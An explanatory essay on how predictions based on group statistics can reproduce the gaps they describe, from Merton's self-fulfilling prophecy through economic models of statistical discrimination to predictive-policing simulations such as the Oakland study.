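# How predictions based on group statistics can reproduce the group differences they describe

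## How a group statistic can help to keep itself true

Schools, employers, lenders, doctors and police forces often have to make decisions about people they know little about. They may have a base rate, which is how common a trait or outcome is in the person's group. If 40% of a group's earlier students finished a course, 40% is a natural first guess at the chance that the group's next student will finish. Economists use the term statistical discrimination for treating people differently because of a belief about their group's average or reliability. The decision-maker may feel no hostility towards the group, and the belief may be accurate.

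The treatment that follows from such a guess can alter the result, and the result then goes into the statistics behind the next guess. The circuit has four steps:

1. An organisation keeps a record of how members of a group have done.
2. Somebody uses the record to predict how a new member of the group will do.
3. The prediction leads to a treatment, such as advice, a job offer, an interest rate or a police patrol.
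4. The person's outcome, which the treatment may have changed, enters the record, and the next prediction starts from there.

A group statistic helps to keep itself true only if every step in the process happens. In their philosophical analysis, *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) point out that a prediction has no effect until someone finds it credible enough to use. Even then, the outcome has to be of a kind that responds to the treatment that follows from the prediction.

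A prediction is self-fulfilling if the actions it prompts help to bring about the predicted outcome. It is self-defeating if those actions make the outcome less likely, as when a warning brings help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an everyday example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A navigation service that forecasts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, which increases the traffic.

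### False beliefs and accurate figures

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which makes the false idea come true. In the essay's opening example, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

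The essay's main example concerns trade unions in the United States. Many white union members believed that Black workers broke strikes and accepted less than the going wage, so the unions kept them out. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers were out of work, with no union to join and few other jobs open to them, and they took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike. White members saw this as confirmation of their view. Merton argued that the exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. This pattern supports his argument, but the essay gives no figures for it, and the unions that admitted Black workers may have differed from the others in other ways.

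The loop in the four steps above can start with a true belief, although Merton's definition requires a false one. A figure about a group can be correct from the first day and still be partly a result of how people treat the group. Merton's own essay comes close to such a case. A "gentleman from Mississippi" cites the number of Black doctors per head, less than a quarter of the white figure, as proof that Black people are inferior. Mississippi at the time spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil. The figure for doctors could be entirely right, but he was wrong to treat it as a measure of Black people's ability, because it was at least partly a result of their schooling.

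King and Mertens therefore drop the condition that the prediction must start out false. Under their definition, it is enough that people's use of the prediction brought about the outcome, even if something else would otherwise have done so. They write that a careless bonfire is still the cause of a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. They call the error usually behind these cases a "process mistake", which means treating something as independent of one's own activity when that activity influences it. A lender with error-free data can still make this mistake by treating credit risk as a fixed property of the applicant and overlooking how a high interest rate affects the applicant's finances.

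### An invented example: the counsellor

Suppose two equally able groups of students, A and B, attend the same college. In both groups, 60% of the students whom the counsellor encourages to take engineering finish the course, compared with 40% of those who take it without encouragement. The counsellor encourages only the group with the better record. Last year's completion rates were 60% for A and 40% for B, because the previous counsellor encouraged only A.

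This year's counsellor reads the record, predicts that 60% of A and 40% of B will finish the course, and encourages A. At the end of the course, 60% of A and 40% of B have finished, exactly as predicted, and the same predictions will be right in later years. Statisticians would call them calibrated, which means that the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The counsellor believes nothing false about the figures and may wish group B well. Yet the encouragement causes the entire 20-point gap, and nobody can discover this from the record because it includes no encouraged students from B.

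A small chance difference is enough to start this process. If A had happened to be at 51% and B at 50% in some early year, the same policy would have given all the encouragement to A, and a year later A would have been at 60% and B at 40%.

Suppose the counsellor instead treats the 40% as a warning. Group B gets support that raises its completion rate to 60%, and A keeps its encouragement. The prediction for B is now wrong by 20 points, but only because the counsellor used it to help B. Anyone who judged the counsellor's forecasts by their accuracy would conclude that they had got worse. Merton mentioned this type of prediction in a footnote, calling it a "suicidal prophecy", but did not pursue it. One practical risk is that a successor who sees 60% for both groups may conclude that B no longer needs support and withdraw it, which would return B's rate to 40%.

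The numbers are made up, and they say nothing about how often real career guidance works this way, which is a question for audits.

### When a gap shrinks, persists or grows

In the counsellor's original policy the loop reproduced a 20-point gap year after year without enlarging it. People often run the two together when they say that a prediction "reinforces" inequality. A short formula separates them:

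g(next) = k·g + d

Here g is this round's gap between the groups, in percentage points, and d is the gap that would exist without the loop. The loop strength, k, is the share of this round's gap that the treatment carries into the next round. The formula assumes that k and d stay the same in every round.

The gap g stops changing when the next round's gap, k·g + d, equals g. This happens at g = d/(1 − k). With d = 2 and k = 0.8, that is 2/0.2, or 10 points. If the groups start level, the gap grows to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and approaches 10. If they start 30 points apart, it shrinks to 26, then 22.8, and approaches 10 from above. The same loop can therefore widen a small difference and narrow a large one. Once the gap has settled at 10 points, eight come from the treatment and two from outside the loop.

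The table shows how a gap that starts at 10 points changes under other loop strengths, with d = 2 throughout. A negative gap means the group that was behind is now ahead.

| Loop strength k | Gap in the next three rounds | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 2, 2, 2 | 2 points |
| 0.8 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 points |
| 1 | 12, 14, 16 | grows until something caps it |
| 1.2 | 14, 18.8, 24.6 | grows faster and faster until something caps it |
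| −0.5 | −3, 3.5, 0.25 | about 1.3 points |

A negative k describes treatment that works against the existing gap, such as extra teaching for whichever group is behind. With k = −0.5, the gap overshoots zero at first and then settles at 2/1.5, or about 1.3 points, which is less than the 2 points that would exist without the loop. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude that feedback in automated decisions can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias.

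In the formula, the gap grows without limit when k is 1 or more. Real completion rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points, and usually another limit stops the growth sooner, for instance when a school has no more encouragement to give.

The value of d matters as much as k. If d is zero and k is 0.8, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16, then 12.8, and eventually to nothing. A treatment that passes on most of an old gap will therefore still let it disappear if nothing else adds to it. The counsellor's gap persisted with d at zero because, once it had reached 20 points, the policy passed on all of it. However, a single value of k cannot describe that policy at every size of gap, because the policy turns any lead into a lead of 20 points.

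The same arithmetic appears in computer science. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies software that developers repeatedly retrain on data influenced by its own predictions. In the simplest version, the average outcome is a fixed part plus β times the last prediction, where β corresponds to k. With retraining, the predictions settle at the fixed part divided by (1 − β) if β lies between −1 and 1, but there is no stable point at β = 1.

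### Three kinds of loop

The formula leaves open what exactly the treatment changes. There are three possibilities, and each calls for a different remedy.

In an outcome loop, treatment changes what people do, learn or become. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a lender who charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

In a record loop, treatment changes only what someone observes and writes down. If a police force sends more patrols to a district, officers will record more offences there, even if residents behave as before.

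In a learning loop, the decision-maker learns only about the people it selects, so it stays poor at judging those it rejects. An employer, for example, sees how well its recruits work but not how well the applicants it turned away would have worked. Economists have formally modeled employers in both this loop and the outcome loop.

An outcome loop and a record loop can occur in the same classroom. King and Mertens describe a teacher who expects a student to succeed. If the teacher sets harder exercises and the student rises to them, the student has learned more, and any examiner would find the improvement. If the teacher only marks the student's essays more generously, the high grade reflects the teacher's expectation and the student hasn't changed. A multiple-choice test with an agreed answer key leaves little room for generous marking, so the student's score on it would rise in the outcome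 loop but not in the record loop. Better marking or measurement can't fix a learning loop, because it produces no results for people who never got the chance. The decision-maker has to select some of the people it would otherwise reject.

Published work classifies these loops in other ways. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five kinds, according to which part of an automated decision process the decision feeds back into. One kind covers people who no longer enter the process at all, as when applicants from a group with low admission rates stop applying. They reserve the phrase "outcome feedback loop" for loops in which decisions alter the outcome itself. King and Mertens use the phrase for any loop in which the results of past predictions become data for new ones, so their definition also includes the police patrols.

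### Why accuracy cannot show whether a loop is present

When a prediction is bad, the outcome usually differs from it, and the mismatch prompts someone to look for the fault, but a self-fulfilling prediction produces no mismatch. King and Mertens call the result "errors without error signals" and illustrate it with a thought experiment about police captains in one city.

The captains receive daily software forecasts of which locations will have high crime. Nobody knows that a bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they make more arrests and file more reports. After a month, the recorded crime rates broadly match the forecasts, and the captain trusts the software more than before. Another captain rotates officers through the hotspots to share the hard postings fairly, but keeps the number in each place the same. That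 captain's figures show no more crime in the hotspots than elsewhere, so the captain begins to suspect a fault in the software. A captain who kept officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress would also see the forecasts fail. The forecasts are equally worthless in all three cases, and they match the records only in the first because that captain's orders led to the extra arrests and reports.

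The scenario is invented, and real hotspot forecasts are not random. But the scenario shows that a match between forecast and record can come from the use of the forecast as easily as from its quality. If the captain's department then feeds the new arrest figures into the software, the error becomes part of the evidence for the next forecast.

A loop can reach a state in which its forecasts come true even if it is not self-fulfilling. In the table, the loop with k = −0.5 works against the gap, but once the gap has settled at 1.3 points, a forecast of 1.3 points is correct every time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more general proof from the 1950s, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. It shows that if the outcome lies within fixed limits and varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one possible forecast would come true if published.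 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare these states to echo chambers, because people who collect data there find no reason to doubt the model.

A gap that stays at 10 points year after year fits d = 2 with k = 0.8, d = 5 with k = 0.5, or d = 10 with no loop at all. So neither a critic who points to a stable, well-predicted difference nor a defender who points to the accurate predictions has shown whether there is a loop. Hardt proves that the loop strength, k, can be calculated from successive rounds while the gap is still changing. If the gap goes from 2 to 3.6 to 4.88, the second change (1.28) divided by the first (1.6) gives k = 0.8. The method fails once the gap has settled. It also fails if outside conditions shift between rounds, because the changes then combine the loop's effect with other effects.

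Comparing the periods before and after a prediction came into use can help, but it depends on what one measures. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* with a medical example constructed from realistic assumptions. A hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients decides to reserve it for those with the longest expected survival, which a model predicts from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who would have benefited now die sooner, and the model distinguishes patients who die early from those who live longer even better than it did before.

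Calibration behaves differently from this ability to rank patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simplified setting with two kinds of patient and one earlier treatment policy for everybody. They prove that a model can stay calibrated there after its introduction only if it did not change any treatment that affects outcomes. A loss of calibration when a model comes into use therefore suggests that the model is altering outcomes, for better or worse, although other policies may have changed at the same time. The counsellor's college could not use this clue, because encouragement there has followed the record for as long as the record has existed.

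Varying the treatment on purpose does settle the matter. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives a random selection of care-givers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients. The counsellor could more simply encourage a randomly chosen half of each group. Within a year the figures would be 60% with encouragement and 40% without, in both A and B.

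## Economic models of employers and workers

The invented counsellor followed a fixed rule of encouraging whichever group had the better record. Since the early 1970s, economists have used mathematical models to study whether a similar loop could persist in a labour market where employers only want productive workers and workers only want good jobs. Economists use these models to prove what can happen under stated assumptions, and much of the argument about them is about whether the assumptions are reasonable.

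### Judging one person from a noisy test

In 1972 the American economist Edmund Phelps published *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, a short paper about employers who cannot observe an applicant's ability directly. The employer sees a test score, y, which is the applicant's ability plus a random error. The employer also knows m, the average ability in the applicant's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best estimate of ability as a weighted average:

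estimate = γy + (1 − γ)m

The weight γ is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. The less reliable the test, the more the estimate depends on the group average.

Suppose two applicants both score 60, but one comes from a group with an average of 50 and the other from a group with an average of 40. If γ is 0.6, their estimates are 56 and 52. If γ is 0.9, they are 59 and 58. The gap between the estimates is (1 − γ) times the gap between the group averages, so it shrinks as the test improves but disappears only if the test is perfect (γ = 1).

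An employer's estimate of an applicant can depend on the applicant's group even when the group averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 50, but the test has a reliability of 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B. An applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 68 in group A and 62 in group B. At a score of 30, group B gets the higher estimate, 38 compared with 32 for group A. If employers hire everyone and pay each person the estimated value of their work, the two groups earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain therefore deny that this is economic discrimination, which they define as unequal pay for equal productivity.

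The balance disappears when jobs are scarce. An employer with few jobs to fill hires the applicants with the highest estimates, who come mostly from group A because the estimates for group B bunch around the average. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe a proof by Cornell and Welch that the probability of group A taking every job approaches one as the number of applicants per job rises.

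Phelps's formula does not by itself produce a feedback loop, because it takes m and γ as given and the employer's estimate changes neither. The applicant with an estimate of 52 is as able after the decision as before it, and next year's applicants from the same group will again average 40. A feedback loop requires that the employer's treatment of applicants affect either the group's ability or the employer's skill in judging it.

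Lundberg and Startz took a step towards this in a 1983 model, which Fang and Moro also describe. Workers can train before they apply, but each extra point of ability raises the employer's estimate by only γ points, where γ is the test's reliability. Training therefore pays less when the test is noisy, and the best amount of training is proportional to γ. With reliabilities of 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B, group B trains a third less. Its average ability is then lower, and employers who notice this are right. However, this gap depends on an initial difference in how well the test works for each group.

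### When workers respond to what employers expect

Kenneth Arrow argued in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973) that two groups can diverge without any such initial difference. In his model, as Fang and Moro describe it, an employer has to pay to find out whether a worker is skilled. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and each check costs 10. If half of a group is skilled, the employer makes two checks for every skilled worker found, and competition between employers pushes the skilled wage to 80. If only a quarter is skilled, finding one takes four checks and the wage is 60.

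Suppose that unskilled work pays 50, so that acquiring the skill is worth 30 to the first group and 10 to the second. If half of the workers in each group can acquire it for less than 30, and a quarter for less than 10, then half of the first group and a quarter of the second will acquire it, as employers believed. This can happen even if the two groups have the same costs and talents. Fang and Moro criticize the model because a worker who fails the check earns nothing, so unskilled workers would have no reason to apply for skilled jobs.

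Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, rebuilt the argument around job assignment, because paying two groups different wages for the same job is illegal and fairly easy to detect. Their model has an ordinary job that anyone can do and a better-paid, demanding job that only qualified workers do well. Workers become qualified through an investment of effort, such as studying hard at school. Employers cannot see this investment, but they see a test result that tends to be higher for qualified workers. They give the demanding job to everyone whose result reaches a certain standard.

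A worker invests if

c ≤ ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- c is the worker's own cost of becoming qualified, which varies from person to person.
- ω is what the demanding job is worth to the worker, over and above the ordinary one.
- s is the standard that employers apply to the worker's group.
- F_u(s) is the probability that an unqualified worker falls short of the standard.
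- F_q(s) is the probability that a qualified worker falls short of it.

The expression in brackets is therefore how much investing raises the worker's chance of getting the demanding job. It is zero if employers accept everyone or nobody, and highest at some standard in between.

The standard depends on what employers believe. Let π be the share of a group that they think is qualified, and s*(π) the most profitable standard for a group with that share. A lower π leads to a tougher standard, because a middling signal is then more likely to come from an unqualified worker. Let G(x) be the share of workers whose cost is x or less. The belief confirms itself if

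π = G(ω[F_u(s*(π)) − F_q(s*(π))])

On the right-hand side of the equation, employers' belief about the share of workers who invest determines the standard, the standard determines the value of investing, and G converts that value into the share who actually invest. In equilibrium, this share equals employers' initial belief. If the equation has two solutions, one group can settle at one and another group at the other.

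Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test that only qualified workers can pass and only unqualified workers can fail. The result is unclear for 30% of qualified workers and 20% of unqualified workers. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ω is 0.7, and an employer gains 2 from a qualified worker in the demanding job and loses 3 from an unqualified one. The employer then does best to assign workers with unclear results to the demanding job if at least half of their group is qualified.

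If employers believe that at least half of group A is qualified, its qualified workers are certain to get the demanding job and its unqualified workers have a 20% chance of getting it. Investing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56% of the group invests. If employers believe that less than half of group B is qualified, its qualified workers have a 70% chance and its unqualified workers have none. Investing is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% invest. Both beliefs are therefore correct. The 7-point gap in qualifications leads to a much larger gap in jobs, with 65% of A and 34% of B in the demanding one.

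This is an outcome loop, because group B actually becomes less qualified. But the groups started out identical, and the model would work equally well with their labels swapped. It explains how a gap can persist, but which group is behind depends on history. An employer who attributes the gap to an inborn limitation of group B makes the "process mistake" that King and Mertens describe.

An employer who understood the loop could not end it alone. Workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm's more lenient standard hardly changes the return on investing. All employers would have to change together. In this model, group A would lose nothing if they did, because each group's outcome depends only on the standard it faces. Fang and Moro contrast this with a later model by Moro and Norman, in which firms need both kinds of worker and competition sets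 wages. In that model, when one group invests more, the other gains less from investing, so the leading group can benefit from the gap.

### What a quota does to the belief

If employers' expectations hold group B back, the government could force employers to treat the groups alike. The simplest rule would require them to apply the same standard to everyone, but to enforce this, a regulator would need to see all the information that employers use. Coate and Loury therefore study a rule about results, under which employers must place the same share of each group in the demanding job.

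Such a quota can permanently end the belief if a tougher standard always reduces the share of a group that gets the demanding job, even after workers have adjusted their investment to it. Two groups can then have equal shares only if they face the same standard, and under the same standard they invest equally. Employers no longer find any difference between the groups, and the government can withdraw the quota without effect. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect this if the test reveals little about who has invested, or if the average worker would not find the investment worthwhile even with the strongest possible incentives.

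Neither condition holds in the numerical example. Suppose that group B makes up 5% of the workforce. Employers have to raise the share of B workers in the demanding job from 34% to 65%, the same as for group A. Giving B workers the benefit of the doubt raises the share to only 59%, so employers also promote some who failed the test. That costs them less than demoting members of the much larger group A. But B workers now have a fair chance of promotion without investing, so fewer of them invest. The qualified share of group B falls from 49% to about 48% in the next round and eventually settles at 44%. By then both groups hold the demanding job at equal rates, but employers correctly believe that fewer B workers are qualified than before. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. If the government withdraws the quota, employers stop giving group B the benefit of the doubt.

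Both groups could also meet the quota with 56% of each group qualified, but that state is unstable. Close to it, any shortfall in group B grows by about 27% each round (a loop strength of 1.27). The result also requires group B to be small, less than about 8.6% of the workforce with these numbers.

Some evidence suggests that people do not behave as the patronising equilibrium requires. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) tested the model in a laboratory. They easily reproduced the good outcome of a quota but not the patronising one, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. They attribute this to a "certainty effect", a tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. The finding weakens the case that quotas sustain stereotypes, although choosing to invest in an experiment is a poor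 proxy for committing to years of schooling.

### Employers who learn from the people they hire

In Coate and Loury's model, employers judge members of both groups equally accurately. In another family of models, employers get better at judging members of a group as they hire from it. These learning loops can reproduce group differences even if no worker changes their behavior.

Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, set Phelps's employer in motion. In every round a firm receives applicants from a group whose ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It sees a noisy signal of each person's ability, estimates the ability with Phelps's formula, and hires everyone whose estimate is above a fixed bar. The bar is above the group's average. More noise pulls the estimates towards that average, so fewer of them clear the bar. If q is the share of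 applicants hired, P the size of the group and b a positive constant, then

noise variance in the next round = 1/(P·q)^b

The more people a firm hires from a group, the more accurately it can assess the group's next applicants. Baek and Makhdoumi give two reasons: the firm sees how its recruits perform, and those recruits help assess later applicants with similar backgrounds. Both benefits fade as the data age and employees leave, so only recent hiring counts.

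They prove that if the bar is not too high, a group can end up in one of two stable states. In the active state the firm hires a steady share of the group's applicants, and in the inactive state it hires none. The outcome depends on whether the initial noise is above or below a threshold. The table shows the results for a bar of one standard deviation and b = 1. A firm with perfect information would hire 16% of applicants in every row.

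| Group size P | Noise variance at the start | Share hired in the first six rounds (%) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 5.7, 5.8, 5.9, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 | 6.7% |
| 12 | 2.5 | 3.1, 2.7, 2.2, 1.4, 0.4, 0.0 | none |
| 11 | 1.5 | 5.7, 5.4, 5.0, 4.7, 4.3, 3.9 | none |

For a group of size 12, the threshold is a noise variance of about 2. In the last row, the firm stops hiring from a slightly smaller group with the same ability and initial noise, because the group supplies too few recruits to keep the firm's judgement accurate. At size 24, the active state would have a hiring rate of about 12%, nearly twice the rate at size 12. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that, in general, smaller groups need lower initial noise to reach the active state, and that the firm hires a smaller share of them once they reach it.

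The threshold also determines which remedies last. Suppose that the firm hires nobody from a group of size 12, and the government makes it hire 4% of the group's applicants every year for twenty years. The noise variance falls to 2.08, just above the threshold, and stays there. When the policy ends, hiring gradually falls to zero. If the government instead makes the firm hire 5% for a single year, the variance falls to 1.67, and hiring then climbs to 6.7% without further help. Baek and Makhdoumi conclude that the effects of short, drastic interventions last longer than those of mild, long ones. They also prove that matching the hiring rate of a group in the active state is always enough, provided that the disadvantaged group has an active state to reach, which a group of size 11 does not.

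The two states also appeared when Baek and Makhdoumi simulated a more realistic hiring system, with 5,000 applicants a round and a statistical model refitted to each round's recruits. With perfect information the firm would have hired 30% of the applicants. After 100 rounds it was hiring either nobody or between 20% and 25%, and a larger initial data set made the better outcome more likely. Baek and Makhdoumi acknowledge that much of this results from their estimation method, which pulls predictions towards zero when data are scarce. A firm with little data therefore underrates everyone and stops hiring.

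Other economists describe the same difficulty as a "bandit problem", after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to choose between playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying others to learn more. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, imagine a long series of firms that each hire one worker and share what they learn. The two groups are equally skilled, but firms have to learn separately how to read each group's credentials. If the first few minority recruits happen to disappoint, firms underrate later minority applicants and rarely hire them, so they never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. Komiyama and Noda call this "perpetual underestimation".

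The damage is the total skill that firms lose compared with always choosing the best candidate. If the groups are equally large, this loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires means about ten times the loss. The loss per hire therefore shrinks toward zero, and the market corrects itself without help. If the groups differ in size, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of hires, and the market may never correct itself.

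This happens because each firm considers only its own vacancy. A firm that tries an unfamiliar candidate takes a risk, while every later firm benefits from what it learns. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing hires from the group that firms know less about until enough data exist. They are less sure about the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for senior posts. The rule gives minority candidates a chance to show more of their ability, but it can also keep skilled majority candidates from becoming finalists, so Komiyama and Noda prefer to use it temporarily.

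A large employer that will hire again has its own reason to try candidates from less familiar groups. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a model by Li, Raymond and Bergman in which a firm chooses between hiring from groups with a proven record and exploring under-represented groups to learn about their quality. Komiyama and Noda report that Li, Raymond and Bergman's screening method, which gives candidates extra credit when their quality is uncertain, improved the quality and diversity of interviewees.

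The two kinds of model differ on whether the timing of hiring matters. In bandit models old data keep their value, so a firm learns as much from hiring 100 people at once as from hiring one person in each of 100 rounds. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model the timing is decisive, because hiring a few people each round never makes a firm's assessments of the group accurate enough. The advice to intervene briefly and drastically therefore depends on how fast knowledge about a group goes out of date. In an extension where the noise in assessments adjusts only part of the way each round, the threshold is unchanged, but a single year of extra hiring may no longer be enough to cross it.

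### Separate rules or cheaper training

If firms misjudge a group because they read its credentials the same way as everyone else's, a separate rule for each group might help. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) examines this idea in a version of Coate and Loury's model. In this version, the institution repeatedly refits a decision rule based on many features of each applicant, rather than setting a standard on one test.

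Microsoft Research gives an example with the SAT, an American university admission test. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in another. A university that admits everyone above 1400 turns away many qualified students from the first group, so fewer of its members work to become qualified. The next year, fewer qualified applicants score between 1200 and 1500, so the university raises its threshold to 1500, which discourages the first group further. Separate thresholds of 1200 and 1500 would solve the problem. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if a perfect rule exists for each group, using separate rules brings every group to its highest possible rate of qualification.

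When no perfect rule exists, separate rules can do harm, as the earlier example with unclear test results shows. Employers in that example use separate rules, and group B stays at 49% qualified. If they had to use one rule for everyone, they would consider the combined pool, which is more than half qualified as long as group A makes up more than a seventh of it. Everyone would then get the benefit of the doubt, and group B would rise to 56%. If group A were smaller, the common rule would instead lower group A to 49%.

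Subsidising the investment, such as by paying tuition fees, is less sensitive to such details. Liu and colleagues prove that lowering the cost creates an equilibrium in which a larger share of people qualify, whether or not a perfect rule exists. They do not guarantee that this equilibrium is stable, and if one rule covers both groups, the advantaged group may lose. Coate and Loury also expected rewarding workers directly to be more reliable than putting pressure on employers, because such rewards never make the investment less worthwhile.

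### When the belief corrects itself

Aigner and Cain doubted that mistaken beliefs could last. An employer who underrates a group passes over good workers, and a competitor with a more accurate view can hire them and expand. This is a serious objection to theories in which employers are wrong. It does not apply to Coate and Loury's equilibrium, where employers are right about both groups, so no competitor can have a more accurate view. The objection is also weak against perpetual underestimation, because a firm that hires from the underrated group bears the risk, while its rivals also learn from the result.

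Competition might still help if employers started with different beliefs and workers could seek out the more optimistic ones. Coate and Loury leave this case open, since they assume that all employers hold the same belief and that workers meet them at random. A more flexible contract could also help. For example, applicants could put down a deposit that they would lose if they proved unqualified. Only qualified workers would be willing to pay it, so the employer would have no use for the group label.

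In all of these models, better tests help a group if they are better for that group. In Phelps's formula, a higher γ moves weight from the group average to the individual's test score, and language models likewise rely less on labels when they have more details about a person. In Coate and Loury's example, a perfect test would make the investment worth the full 0.7, and 70% of each group would qualify, which is more than either group reached with the noisy test. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, the inactive state disappears if something, such as knowledge that carries over from other groups, keeps the noise permanently below the threshold. But a test that improves only for group A increases the advantage that Lundberg and Startz described.

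Whether employers correct a belief by watching people work depends on what they can learn from the work. Komiyama and Noda cite a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a slight difference in initial beliefs about workers can lead to a large difference in what they earn. For example, an employer with one position who thinks worker A has a 51% chance of being good and worker B a 50% chance will try A first.

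Suppose the employer learns about ability through rare successes. A good worker has a 10% chance of a breakthrough each month, and a bad worker has none. After a month without a breakthrough, the probability that A is good falls from 51% to about 48%. This is below B's 50%, so B gets a turn after a one-month delay. Now suppose the employer learns through rare failures instead. A bad worker has a 10% chance of a serious accident each month, and a good worker has none. After a month without an accident, the probability that A is good rises to about 54%, and A's lead over B grows from 1 point to nearly 4. B then gets a chance only if A has an accident, which never happens if A is good.

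Luck can produce a gap between identical groups, but the gap does not have to last. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models a college that admits the best-qualified people from two identical groups and improves the prospects of those it admits. Chance repeatedly pushes one group ahead, especially if the groups are small, but on average the gap then fades. It fades more slowly the more the college matters for later success. If members of the leading group receive even a slight extra advantage, for example through better-connected friends, a chance lead can become permanent.

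### What a proof of possibility leaves open

Coate and Loury make the modest claim that their result shows statistical discrimination is "a logically consistent notion". Their equation can have one solution or several, depending on how costs vary between workers and how well the test works, and a wage table shows neither. With a different spread of costs, the same employers and the same test would leave both groups at the same level.

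Fitting a model to a known fact is also weak evidence for the model. Baek and Makhdoumi apply theirs to the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision against affirmative action in college admissions. Early figures showed that Black enrolment had fallen at three-quarters of colleges. They suggest, while calling it a simplification, that decades of affirmative action may not have moved admissions past the threshold. But if enrolment had not fallen, the model would have explained that too, by assuming that admissions had passed the threshold.

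Gaps between groups can also persist for reasons unrelated to employers' beliefs. Jackson (2024), in *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots*, lists inherited wealth, limited access to credit and, above all, social networks. If firms fill jobs through referrals and people mostly know others like themselves, a group with few members in an industry will hear of few openings there. Jackson reports that how much rich and poor people mix socially predicts two-thirds of the differences in upward mobility between American communities. This is a correlation, but it makes it hard to conclude that employers' expectations caused a lasting gap just because they could have.

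A firm could test some of the differences between these models by hiring at random from both groups and measuring how well the recruits worked. In Baek and Makhdoumi's basic model, the two groups would do equally well, because they differed only in how well the firm had judged them. In Coate and Loury's example, 56% of the recruits from group A and 49% of those from group B would be qualified. Phelps's employer, facing groups with different averages, would also find a difference. To tell these last two cases apart, employers would have to announce equal standards well in advance and wait for the next generation of workers. If employers' beliefs had caused the gap, group B would then invest as much as group A, but if the gap had another source, it would remain.

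## Mathematical models of software that learns from its own decisions

Unlike the employers and workers in the economic models, who weigh costs against benefits, predictive software follows a fixed procedure. It fits a model to past records and makes forecasts, and its developers later refit the model to records that those forecasts have influenced. Researchers can therefore write this loop as equations or simulate a thousand days of it on a computer. Much of this work concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur and the police send patrols there.

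### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, examined how an algorithm from PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing software, would use drug-crime records from Oakland, California. PredPol was one of the few companies that had published its method. The algorithm divides a city into squares and forecasts each square's crime rate for the next day by adding a boost for every recent recorded crime to a background rate. The boosts fade with time, as aftershocks do. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, not information about race.

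Police records cover only crimes that police know about, so Lum and Isaac needed a separate estimate of drug use. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each square. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city and similar across racial groups, but two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

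Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. The forecasts in this first run did not affect the records, so the disparity came from a skew already in them, not from a feedback loop.

The second run added a feedback loop. Whenever the algorithm sent police to a square, the number of crimes observed there rose by 20%, and later forecasts used the higher figure. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted squares and those for the rest then kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption, this run shows how the algorithm would react to extra observed crimes, but not how many extra crimes real patrols find.

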